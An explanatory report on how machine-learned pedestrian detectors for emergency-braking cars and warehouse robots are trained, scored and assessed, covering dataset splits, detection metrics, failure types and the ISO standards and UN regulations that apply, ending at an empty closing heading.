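# Training, validating and testing machine-learned perception for safety-critical vehicles and robots

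## What learned perception is and what it means to train, validate and test it

Machine-learned perception is the use of trained models, today mostly neural networks, to turn signals from cameras and other sensors into a description of a machine's surroundings. Cars use it to find pedestrians, other vehicles, lane markings and traffic signs, and mobile robots use it to find people and obstacles in their path. The sensors and software together make up the perception system, which usually outputs a list of objects, each with a type and a position. Another part of the machine uses this list to determine whether to steer, slow down or stop.

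If a person is missing from that list, the rest of the machine cannot react to them, and they may get hurt. Engineers have established ways of showing that conventional software is safe enough to use, but these start from a detailed written specification of what the software should do. Machine learning largely lacks such a specification. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), developers replace it with representative datasets, from which the model learns its behaviour. Makers of cars and robots have no common procedure for choosing the data, testing the result or deciding what score is good enough.

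### A braking car and a warehouse vehicle

The running example from here on is a pedestrian detector in a car with a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen. Software searches each image for pedestrians, and if someone is in the car's path and a collision is close, it applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. The function works at speeds up to 50 km/h, at which the car covers almost 14 metres every second. The detector can miss a pedestrian, or it can report one where the road is empty and make the car brake hard in front of following traffic.

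A camera is an ordinary choice of sensor. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of how to check learned components in vehicles, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) called front-facing cameras the most common approach to sensing the traffic around a car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a system similar to the one in the example. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in an industry-grade simulator, and the paper includes the complete safety case for its learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It holds only while its stated assumptions and context hold, so a safety case for one car does not automatically apply to another.

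The stated use must be limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, in which the makers intend a system to work. For the braking car it might cover town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and under street lighting, in dry weather and rain but not in snow.

The robot counterpart is a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse and must stop for people. ISO/IEC (2022), the joint vocabulary for artificial intelligence from the two main international standards bodies, defines a robot as an automation system with actuators that performs tasks in the physical world by sensing its environment and running control software. Taken literally, this definition also covers the braking car. The practical difference is more about who controls the surroundings. In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous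 Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues contrast open-world environments with controlled settings, where the operator can adjust the surroundings to suit the system. A warehouse operator can improve the lighting or keep people out of certain aisles, but a car maker cannot control what enters the road.

### From a sensor signal to a list of objects

A colour frame from a standard high-definition video camera consists of about 6.2 million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels, with three colour values each), none of which indicates a pedestrian on its own. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, follows such frames through a traffic-sign detector. The same steps apply to detecting pedestrians.

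First, software evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It may also reject a frame because the scene is too dark or some pixels are dead, and the vehicle can then fall back to a safe state. Next, the detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each thing it finds; four numbers fix its corners. A classifier then gives each box a label such as "pedestrian" or "car". Many modern detectors produce boxes and labels in one pass, but separating the two still helps when looking for faults, since failing to draw a box around a person and labelling a person "post" are different errors.

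The results of successive frames go into an object database, which tracks each object and estimates where it is and where it is heading. The database has finite capacity, so it has to merge and discard entries. The tracking software can therefore lose a pedestrian whom the network detected correctly, which is one reason a good score for the network alone is limited evidence of how the car will perform.

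Other sensors feed different raw data into the same chain. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which produces a cloud of points with measured positions in three dimensions. Radar does something similar with radio waves and measures distance and relative speed directly, but it gives a coarser outline. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it, for instance from the point where a pedestrian's feet meet the road.

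### What a network learns from labelled examples

In older vision software, engineers chose by hand which image properties to use, such as colours, edges, shapes and textures. Deep neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple calculations, made most of that work unnecessary because they learn useful features directly from the data, as Borg and colleagues explain.

The learning is a matter of fitting. Each training example is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label, here the boxes and classes that belong in it. Paterson and colleagues assume an unknown function *f* that yields the correct label for every image, and training looks for a function *h* that approximates it. The network supplies *h*, with adjustable parameters θ. A loss function *L* measures how far the network's output lies from the label, and training changes θ step by step to make the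 average loss small:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

That is all the training procedure optimises. Nobody programs in a definition of a person. A state-of-the-art network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and an engineer cannot read any of them as a rule about legs or faces. If nearly all the pedestrians in the examples are upright and near a kerb, the fitted function may depend on that posture and position. The aim is generalisation, meaning good output on images outside the training data, and a low training loss is only weak evidence of it.

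Everything also depends on the labels. People draw most of them, following rules that someone devised. Hawkins, for example, requires each box to contain the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden. An annotator who applied that rule to a pedestrian standing behind a parked van would have to guess where the pedestrian's feet are. Machine-learning engineers call such labels "ground truth", but ISO/IEC note that the term does not imply that the label consistently matches the real-world value. "Reference data" is the more careful name for the labels or independent measurements that engineers compare with the detector's output.

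### Training, development and test sets

Developers divide their data into three sets. The network learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the development set to compare candidate models and tune whatever training does not fit, such as the size of the network, the length of training or the confidence at which a box counts as a detection. They use the test set only to estimate how the finished model performs. ISO/IEC require it to share no data with the other two, and Henne and colleagues warn against tuning on it.

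When a team picks the detector that scores best on a set of data, that score is biased upwards, partly because of luck. Suppose a team tests twenty candidate detectors on the same 200 pedestrians, and each would find 90% of pedestrians in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will typically score around 94%, although it is no better than the others. Real candidates share training data and tend to miss the same people, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. Only fresh data can correct the bias.

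The names of these sets vary between documents, so it helps to check how a team used each one. In Hawkins's example, the model trains on the "development data". A further 20% of the roughly 52,000 images form the "internal test data", but the developers use these to choose among many candidate models, so they are a development set in the sense given above. The real test set is the "verification data", which people outside the development team put together.

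### The two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning papers call the development set the validation set, and the EU's AI Act uses the term the same way. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "validation data" as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its learning process, and the validation set may be part of the training set. "Testing data" are used for an independent evaluation before the product goes on sale.

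To a safety engineer, validation comes much later and means showing that the complete system is acceptably safe in its intended use. In the running example, this covers the camera, the tracking software, the brakes, the driver and the streets where the car will travel. So when a machine-learning engineer reports that the pedestrian detector "has passed validation", she may mean that it beat four other candidates on a few thousand images, but a safety engineer could reasonably take her to mean that the car is ready for the road.

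Both meanings occur in the same guidance, so a reader who knows only one of the two professions will misread one of them. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has one clause on "dataset validation", which concerns the data, and another on "AI system safety validation". Hawkins, who applies the document, lists one requirement to evaluate models on "the validation dataset" and another to confirm by "safety validation" that the system meets its safety requirements once it is part of the larger vehicle system.

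From here on, this report calls the data used to compare and tune models the "development set". "Safety validation" refers to validating the complete system in its intended use, not to tuning. "Verification" means checking that a component meets its written requirements, for example that the detector reaches a specified score on the test set.

### Counting hits and misses

To score a pedestrian detector, engineers compare its boxes with the labelled boxes. A true positive (TP) is a reported pedestrian that matches a labelled one. A false positive (FP) is a reported pedestrian with no labelled counterpart. A false negative (FN) is a labelled pedestrian the detector missed. Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). Precision is the share of its reports that were correct, TP / (TP + FP).

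A detector gives every box a confidence value, and someone must choose the threshold above which a box counts as a detection. The invented figures below are for one detector at two thresholds, on test frames with 200 labelled pedestrians.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 180 | 190 |
| False negatives (FN) | 20 | 10 |
| False positives (FP) | 10 | 60 |
| Recall | 180/200 = 0.90 | 190/200 = 0.95 |
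| Precision | 180/190 ≈ 0.95 | 190/250 = 0.76 |

The lower threshold halves the misses and multiplies the false alarms by six. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss and a needless braking each cause on the road. The table has no row for true negatives because the places in an image where no pedestrian stands can't be counted in any sensible way.

Scoring a detector also requires a rule for what counts as a match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the label is a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector reports a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. This output is a true positive if the rule requires an IoU of at least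 0.5, but if the rule requires 0.7, it produces both a false positive and a false negative. Recall and precision therefore mean little unless the matching rule is stated. The same is true of mean average precision, the composite figure that ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2024), a committee draft, lists as the measure for object detection.

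The table counts pedestrians frame by frame, but a car's encounter with one person continues over many frames. A miss rate is close to useless for safety purposes unless it is clear whether it is per frame or per encounter. Suppose the 200 labelled pedestrians are really 20 people, each visible in ten frames. The 20 misses in the left-hand column could be one frame from each person, a gap that tracking software can probably bridge. They could also be all ten frames of two people, whom the car would then never detect. The miss rate per frame is 10% in both cases. If an encounter counts as missed only when no frame yielded a detection, the miss rate per encounter is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

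### Three ways to cause the same accident

ISO separates random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies of AI elements. Any of the three can lead to a car hitting a pedestrian, but each requires different work.

The most familiar cause of a perception failure is a broken part. For example, a solder joint in the camera cracks after years of heat and vibration, and the image freezes. The detector keeps reporting an empty road because the road was empty a few seconds ago. The camera's design was sound, but this unit failed. Engineers can add a check that successive frames differ, and a garage can replace the camera.

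A programming error is in every car that runs the software. For example, a programmer might confuse width and height in the code that scales the bounding boxes back to the original image, so that the braking software places a pedestrian beside the lane when she is in it. Reviewers may find the faulty line by reading the code, and correcting it removes the fault.

Suppose that a woman crouches in the road at dusk to pick up some shopping. The camera works and the code runs as intended, but the network returns no box above the threshold. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance or specification that can cause harm although nothing has broken. UL, a certification company, distinguishes the two kinds. The specification may have been insufficient because the written requirements covered only upright people and nobody collected images of anyone else. UL's example is a type of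 animal that is absent from the training data. Or the requirements may have covered her, but the detector's performance was too limited for a small, dim outline at that distance.

Replacing a part or correcting a line of code cannot fix this kind of failure. More training examples may help where there were too few, but they help much less where the image itself lacks the information. Henne and colleagues point out that more data does not reduce noise from the sensor or from motion blur. In that case, the remaining options are a better sensor, a second kind of sensor, a lower speed or a narrower ODD. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions, and ISO refers functional insufficiencies to a separate standard, ISO 21448.

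The boundary is not always clear. If a bug in the labelling tool shifts every box in the training set up by ten pixels, that is a programming error, but the faulty code never reaches the car. The car instead runs a network that fits the displaced boxes well, and no review of the vehicle's own software will reveal the mistake.

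## Why car makers and robot makers have no shared method

Car makers and robot makers have no shared method partly because no specification exists for recognising a pedestrian. Testers at two different companies could derive much the same test cases from a conventional program's specification. Several other obstacles to a common method result from the missing specification or add to the difficulty.

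### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

"Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement for a whole car, but engineers run into trouble when they try to refine it into conditions on an image. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that "pedestrian" is a human category that rules capture only in part, and that people also need examples to learn it.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined how far rules could go in specifying a pedestrian. An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule misses wheelchair users and anyone whose head is hidden behind a sign. They also proposed that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, which lets software discard some false detections. The 2017 paper had set the limit at nine feet, and a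 performer on stilts can exceed both. More fundamentally, software has to find legs and a torso before it can apply the first rule, and these are no easier to specify than a pedestrian.

Some partial rules can be checked without labels. For example, moving the contents of an image one pixel to the right should not change whether it contains a pedestrian. If *F* is the classifier and *g* the shift, then F(g(I)) = F(I) should hold for every image I. But a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" also passes this test, so such rules can only supplement a labelled test set.

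Salay and Czarnecki also suggested changing the requirement. They argued that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified precisely and programmed conventionally using lidar or radar, and that a system that detects all obstacles detects all pedestrians. This doesn't help the braking car much, because it has only a camera and needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even at a hard 8 m/s². At longer range, a car that brakes for every obstacle would also have to brake for drifting plastic bags.

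Each maker decides for itself how to label objects. One may label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist, so their test sets measure different things.

The lack of a complete specification does not rule out a common test, since countries test human drivers without fully specifying good driving. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, describes a driving licence as based on trust that a person who has passed the tests is a "safe enough" operator. But a neural network needs far more test cases than a person, because an examiner can assume that a person who recognises one pedestrian will recognise another in different clothes, and cannot assume this of a network.

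### Safety methods written for readable code

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can trace each piece of software back to a requirement, and each requirement back to a hazard. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and recommends more rigorous methods at the higher levels. Engineers set the level based on how often the dangerous situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how bad the injuries would be.

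In 2017 Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 of ISO 26262's 75 software techniques that apply to individual software units. Some, such as testing at boundary values, work unchanged on a neural network because they don't depend on how the component was built. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together. About 40% don't apply at all. For example, the rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a trained network.

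In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of 83 methods remain usable if engineers lack a specification, or if they cannot interpret the implementation. For each ASIL, they gave a method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if the standard highly recommends it, then divided the total weight of the usable methods by the total weight of all the methods. They averaged the results over the four ASILs. They use "verification" to mean examining the design or code, and "testing" to mean running the code.

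| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems at once, and the table does not cover that case. A method that is usable when both problems are present must also be usable when only one is, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable.

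These figures are dated, because they refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, and ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. They also depend on the researchers' own judgement of which methods apply, and they give a naming convention much the same weight as a serious check. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) took a more favourable view of the same work, saying that engineers could use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques. But they pointed out that nobody had assessed how well those techniques would find the faults peculiar to machine learning.

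Radlak and colleagues explain that a maker must either produce each document ISO 26262 requires or argue why it is unnecessary. Where the standard's method doesn't fit a neural network, each company writes its own argument and chooses its own substitute, so methods tend to differ between companies.

### What Swedish engineers said in six workshops

Borg and colleagues heard much the same from practitioners. Their project included a Swedish research institute, the truck maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. They held six workshops at monthly meetings while reviewing the research literature, and used a camera that detects animals on the road as a common example for discussion.

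The participants wanted robustness above all, meaning few misses and few false alarms even at dusk, in rain or in sun glare, but in practice they usually used the word loosely to mean "something you can trust". They also could not settle several questions about how ISO 26262 applied, and each answer leads to a different test programme. They were unsure whether a network is a software unit or a larger component, and whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, so that the standard's target failure rates would apply. They also had not settled what complete test coverage means for a network, or which accuracy measure belongs in a requirement.

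They were most interested in a "safety cage", a monitor that checks whether the camera input resembles the training data and hands control to conventional software if it does not.

Borg and colleagues then surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, 20 of them from the automotive industry and 14 from aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate machine-learned features, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The practitioners rated simulated test cases as the most promising remedy and probabilistic methods as the least promising, although academic papers had mostly proposed mathematical proof, control theory and probabilistic methods. None of the solutions in the reviewed literature dealt with specifying requirements.

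This is limited evidence about the whole industry. The researchers describe the workshops as ad hoc and hard to replicate, they recruited survey respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be a machine-learning expert. The evidence is also nine years old. But the questions about coverage and accuracy measures are still good, because they come from how neural networks work and not from the state of the technology in 2017.

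### Different cameras on different streets

Even a maker with a sound test could not simply pass its results to another maker. Car and truck makers at the same workshops asked how far images from a car's camera could be used to train a truck's perception system, because a truck's camera sits much higher.

Some of the difference is geometric. In the image from a level camera at height *h* with focal length *f* in pixels, the feet of a pedestrian at distance *d* appear f·h/d pixels below the horizon. If f = 1,000 and the pedestrian is 20 metres away, her feet appear 65 pixels below the horizon from a car camera at 1.3 metres and 130 pixels below it from a truck camera at 2.6 metres. Software set up for the car would calculate her distance from the truck as 10 metres, half the true distance.

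An engineer can correct that by entering the new height. The change in appearance is harder to correct, because the truck's camera looks down on people and shows more of their heads and shoulders than the training images may have. The workshop participants also said that the camera's aperture and orientation, and even the city and country, must match the intended use.

A perception system's performance depends on where it is used, because weather and people vary from place to place. The International Transport Forum warns that a system trained in the dry western United States may need further validation before it is used in snow or heavy rain. It also cites a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors in which the share of children missed was on average 20% higher than the share of adults missed. The same detector would therefore score worse outside a primary school than outside an office block.

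There is little evidence of how much performance a detector loses in such a move. Borg and colleagues raised the question of trucks but did not measure the loss, and the Forum offered its remark about snow as a warning, without experimental evidence. Some reuse makes sense. The workshops discussed training first on simulated images, then on public datasets and finally on local data. This can save a maker a good deal of data collection, but the maker still cannot rely on another company's test result.

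### Data that companies keep to themselves

Borg and colleagues call labelled data "truly hard currency" for anyone building these systems, and companies treat it that way. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study with insiders at companies developing automated vehicles, found two main obstacles to sharing safety-critical data. The data themselves contain critical knowledge, and companies regard safety knowledge as a competitive asset, not a public good. In the running example, a collection of near misses with pedestrians would show a competitor which situations the braking car handles badly and which ones its maker has learned to look for.

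The International Transport Forum adds that large firms want to protect their market position, and start-ups want to protect their one advantage. Companies may also worry about liability for faults in someone else's data, or find that their data formats don't match.

Sharing does happen when the terms suit contributors. Safety Pool, a British database, has gathered 250,000 test scenarios. Contributors earn credits based on how unusual and valid their scenarios are, and spend them on access to other people's. A scenario can describe how a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van without including the camera images, so sharing it probably gives away less than sharing the images would.

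Secrecy is also only a partial explanation, because companies could use a shared test without sharing their training data. A neutral body could collect its own test images and keep them secret, although it would have to pay for them and deal with the differences between cameras.

### When there is no list of objects to inspect

All the tests described so far compare a list of detected objects with labels, but an end-to-end driving model may not produce such a list. Salay and colleagues give the example of a 2016 network that turned raw sensor data directly into steering commands, without separate steps for finding lanes or planning a path.

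A tester cannot count the pedestrians that an end-to-end model misses. Salay and colleagues argued that such a model has no software units, meaning parts that engineers can develop and check separately. Researchers may find a part of the network that seems to respond to people, but that structure emerged in training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end use. The 2018 report and Radlak and colleagues both left end-to-end models outside their scope, so the main attempts to adapt the standard do not cover them.

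Engineers can still test the vehicle's behaviour. They can move a dummy into the road and record whether the car brakes, how early, and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy. They can also count how often it brakes needlessly. The International Transport Forum likewise holds that an authority cannot certify an automated vehicle by testing each element and adding up the results, and must assess its driving as a whole, in simulation, on test tracks and in traffic.

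But behavioural tests cost more and make failures harder to diagnose. If the car hits the dummy, engineers cannot easily tell whether the model failed to detect it or detected it and misjudged its path. Recorded images are also much less useful, because once the model brakes earlier than the recording car did, the next frame shows a scene that would no longer occur.

Developers can train the model to output a list of objects alongside its driving commands, and a tester can then score that list as usual. But a good score would not show that the model's braking depends on the list. Salay and Czarnecki similarly argued that an explanation cannot support a safety argument if the model learned to give it because it sounds reasonable to people, since it may not reflect how the model reached its output.

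Standards lag behind such changes. The Forum's report appeared in 2025 but began with a roundtable in January 2023, and it still describes vehicles that use separate models for perception, planning and control. The braking car has that older design, so a perception test still suits it. A common procedure for the whole industry would have to cover both the older and newer designs.

### Many kinds of robot

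Robot makers face most of these difficulties too, and they have less in common with one another than car makers do, because cars use the same roads. A warehouse vehicle, a robot arm and a farm machine encounter people in different postures and at different distances and speeds, so a pedestrian test that is useful for one may be worthless for another.

Safety standards also differ by industry. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and different industries have written their own versions of it, including ISO 26262 for cars. According to Radlak and colleagues, IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against using artificial intelligence, so it contains no common method for those industries to adapt. ISO has one committee for robots and another for industrial trucks, so different groups of experts can be responsible for the standards covering a robot arm and the driverless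 pallet vehicle beside it.

Small markets probably make this worse. A company that sells a few hundred machines a year has to recover the cost of a labelled dataset from those sales, while a car maker can spread it over a million vehicles. This explanation is an inference from costs and has less support than the others here.

### Would a fixed test do more harm than good?

Some leading experts on these problems would be wary of a fixed test. Borg and colleagues point out that safety standards record the best available practice, and they found no agreement on what that was for neural networks. A test written too early could commit the industry to poor measures for years. Borg and colleagues still thought that closing the gap would probably require new standards. Radlak and colleagues preferred to fit machine learning into ISO 26262, because a separate standard would take long negotiations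 and might contradict the existing ones.

The other worry is that makers will tune their systems to the test. If an authority announces that a dummy 1.8 metres tall will cross from the right at walking pace, makers will collect many images of exactly that. The International Transport Forum warns that their systems could then be much less safe in other situations. Something similar has happened in research. KITTI, a public dataset for detecting objects around a car, ranks detectors by average precision. Radlak and colleagues complain that researchers concentrated on this one number, although missing labels or a poor split between training and test data might explain some of the detectors' weaknesses. For comparison, they cite a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision.

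Without a common test, outsiders cannot compare one company's claims with another's. If two makers report that they find 95% of pedestrians, but one counts frames and the other counts encounters, a regulator or buyer learns almost nothing from comparing the two figures.

The Forum's answer to tuning is to select scenarios at random, keep updating them and add extensive driving in public traffic. That makes it harder to prepare for particular cases, but it also makes results harder to compare, because a car tested this year and one tested three years ago will have faced different scenarios. An authority could keep some scenarios constant for comparison and change the rest.

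The case for delaying a fixed pass mark is much stronger than the case for delaying common reporting rules, because nobody can yet justify one number for every car and street. Makers could agree now to state whether a miss rate is per frame or per encounter, who was in the test set and which matching rule they used, without yet settling how many misses are acceptable.

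## What road-vehicle standards and regulations require

Under most of the main road-vehicle standards and UN regulations, the manufacturer sets its own targets, explains why they are good enough and collects evidence that the product meets them. None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors.

Bodies such as ISO publish standards, which are voluntary, although a car maker can require a supplier to follow one by contract. Governments issue regulations, which can keep a car off the market. In the EU and Japan, for instance, a maker cannot sell a car without type approval, an authority's certificate that the vehicle type meets the regulations.

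### Five voluntary standards

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings that comes from sensors and algorithms. Its examples include emergency intervention systems, so it covers a human-driven car with automatic emergency braking.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that could make a system behave dangerously even though nothing in it has broken. For the braking car, these might include low sun, headlights reflecting off a wet road or a crouching pedestrian. The developers then improve the system's design or restrict its use. They test the system in the dangerous situations they know about, and in ordinary traffic to find others. They must define how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the standard gives no figure.

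ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls only under ISO/PAS 8800. An annex covers how to identify software units within a neural network, a question the Swedish engineers could not settle. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, needs less international agreement than a full standard. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

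ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers self-driving vehicles, and one of its annexes applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to them. UL 4600 covers autonomous products that work without human supervision, and consists largely of topics that a safety case must address. A UN working group on AI included all five in a reading list, which is available on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents.

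| Document | Issuer and force | What a perception developer has to do | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ISO, voluntary | Trace software to safety requirements and hazards, and use stricter methods at higher ASILs | Which methods to substitute where the listed ones don't fit a neural network |
| ISO 21448 | ISO, voluntary | Find conditions in which a system without faults becomes dangerous, and reduce the risk | How much risk may remain, and how long to search for unknown conditions |
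| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO, voluntary | Set safety requirements for the AI, manage data, test, analyse failures and monitor the system in use | Metrics, thresholds, model type and amount of data |
| ISO/TS 5083 | ISO, voluntary | Show how perception supports the safety of the whole automated vehicle | The safety target and how to divide it among the parts |
| UL 4600 | UL, voluntary | Supply claims and evidence for the safety case, and address each listed topic or justify leaving it out | The pass mark, since the standard has none |

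### From requirement to operation in ISO/PAS 8800

The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 starts from a requirement derived from vehicle-level hazard and risk analysis. ISO leaves that analysis to the other standards, so a perception developer needs its results before starting. For the braking car, the requirement might be to brake for any pedestrian in its path.

Engineers turn this into safety requirements for the AI system. They describe the inputs it must handle, which here means every image the camera could deliver within the ODD. They also decide which output errors to restrict, such as losing a pedestrian for several frames in a row, and choose metrics and thresholds for those errors.

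Developers then select a type of model and the architecture around it. They might add radar, or a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. The dataset has its own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance.

The team first tests the trained component alone, then integrates it with the rest of the AI system and tests the combination, partly in simulation and partly with physical hardware. Safety validation comes last. The team also analyses any failures found in testing. If most of the missed pedestrians are people in dark coats at dusk, the team looks for the cause and returns to an earlier step, perhaps to collect more dusk images or to narrow the ODD. ISO describes this way of reducing risk as iterative.

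After the car goes on sale, the maker collects field data, evaluates any new risk and may have to retrain the model. A retrained model needs validation again, and possibly a new approval, before the maker sends it to customers' cars. The maker also periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument, which is the reasoning in the safety case that connects the evidence to the claim of safety.

A separate clause deals with confidence in the software tools. This matters for faults like the labelling-tool bug described earlier.

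ISO writes in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. It attributes this to the wide range of uses for AI and how quickly the technology changes. ISO instead offers principles for an argument specific to each project.

Two makers can both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and choose very different thresholds, because it doesn't specify any. An assessor can check that each maker has set a threshold and documented the reasons, but has no required value to compare it with. ISO's reasons for not setting values are good for a document that covers both engine controllers and pedestrian detectors. They are less convincing for a single narrow function such as emergency braking, for which regulators do set fixed tests.

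### Emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets international vehicle rules that vary with how driving is divided between car and driver. UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans. Authorities test the whole vehicle in set scenarios, and nobody inspects the detector's miss rate.

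The UN text applies the pedestrian scenario only to vehicles that a manufacturer submits for approval in that scenario. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* changes the wording so that the scenario applies to all vehicles.

Testing in darkness is a larger gap. The World Forum's group on emergency braking agreed in Tokyo on 2–4 November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians are a priority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group plans for the new requirements to enter into force in September 2028, with transitional periods to 2030 or 2031. The example car's ODD includes lamp-lit streets at night, so for several years its maker will have to find its own way to show that the car brakes in the dark.

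UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help to steer and control speed while the driver stays involved. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible even when the system starts a manoeuvre. The regulation accepts that such a system may not comply fully with every country's traffic rules, because the driver's continued involvement should compensate. This reasoning depends on the driver paying attention, and the regulation treats overreliance on the system as a possible safety risk that grows as the system improves.

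UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 cover automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task within an ODD. When the detector in such a system misses someone, there may be no person watching the road. These systems start at Level 3 on the scale of the engineering society SAE, where a person may look away from the road but must take over when the system requests it. Neither regulation applies to the braking car, but both would apply if its maker put the same detector into a driverless taxi.

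### What a maker of automated vehicles has to show

The World Forum adopted the two texts on 24 June 2026, and their technical content is largely the same. They require the maker to have a safety management system, a company-wide set of processes for finding and controlling risks from the design of the vehicles until they go out of use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that auditors check this system. At the driverless taxi company, an auditor might ask who decides whether a newly discovered kind of failure to detect pedestrians is serious enough to stop the fleet.

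The maker also has to write a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Covington, the safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type-approval authority reviews it under the UN Regulation, while the GTR also allows review by another assessor whom the country designates.

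The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that regulators will not accept any one of these as sufficient. Each has a weakness for testing perception. A simulator can produce thousands of variations on a child running out from behind a van, but the results mean little if the detector reacts differently to simulated images than to real ones. The rules therefore include criteria for judging whether a simulator is credible. A test track uses real cameras and real light, but it uses dummies in place of people and covers only a few scenarios. On public roads everything is real, but dangerous encounters are rare.

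After release, the maker must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder. The European Commission is studying measures that could warn of danger before anyone is hurt. It tested two simple ones on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

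These measures can miss perception failures because a car can calculate its distance only to things it has detected. If it drives close past a pedestrian it did not detect, its own log may show nothing unusual. The maker would need another source, such as a second sensor or a person reviewing recorded video, to discover the missed detection.

### Fewer fixed tests and pass marks

The rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the rules, described them this way to the World Forum in March 2026. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the GTR does not prescribe a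 single performance metric.

This makes it harder for makers to tune a system to a known test, which was one of the main objections to a fixed procedure. It also lets them use new methods without waiting for an amendment. But the result depends much more on the skill of the safety case reviewer, and two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

A perception developer cannot derive a permitted miss rate from the benchmark of a competent and careful driver, because there is no standard figure for how often such a driver fails to notice a pedestrian at dusk. In July 2026, experts working on the guidance discussed a clarification that would treat the benchmark as a general concept, with each manufacturer explaining how it determines and applies the comparison.

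The rules also leave unsettled what a vehicle must respond to. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to the session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to look at the proposal again. Developers need to know what a vehicle must respond to before they decide which objects annotators should label.

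### An objection period until the end of January 2027

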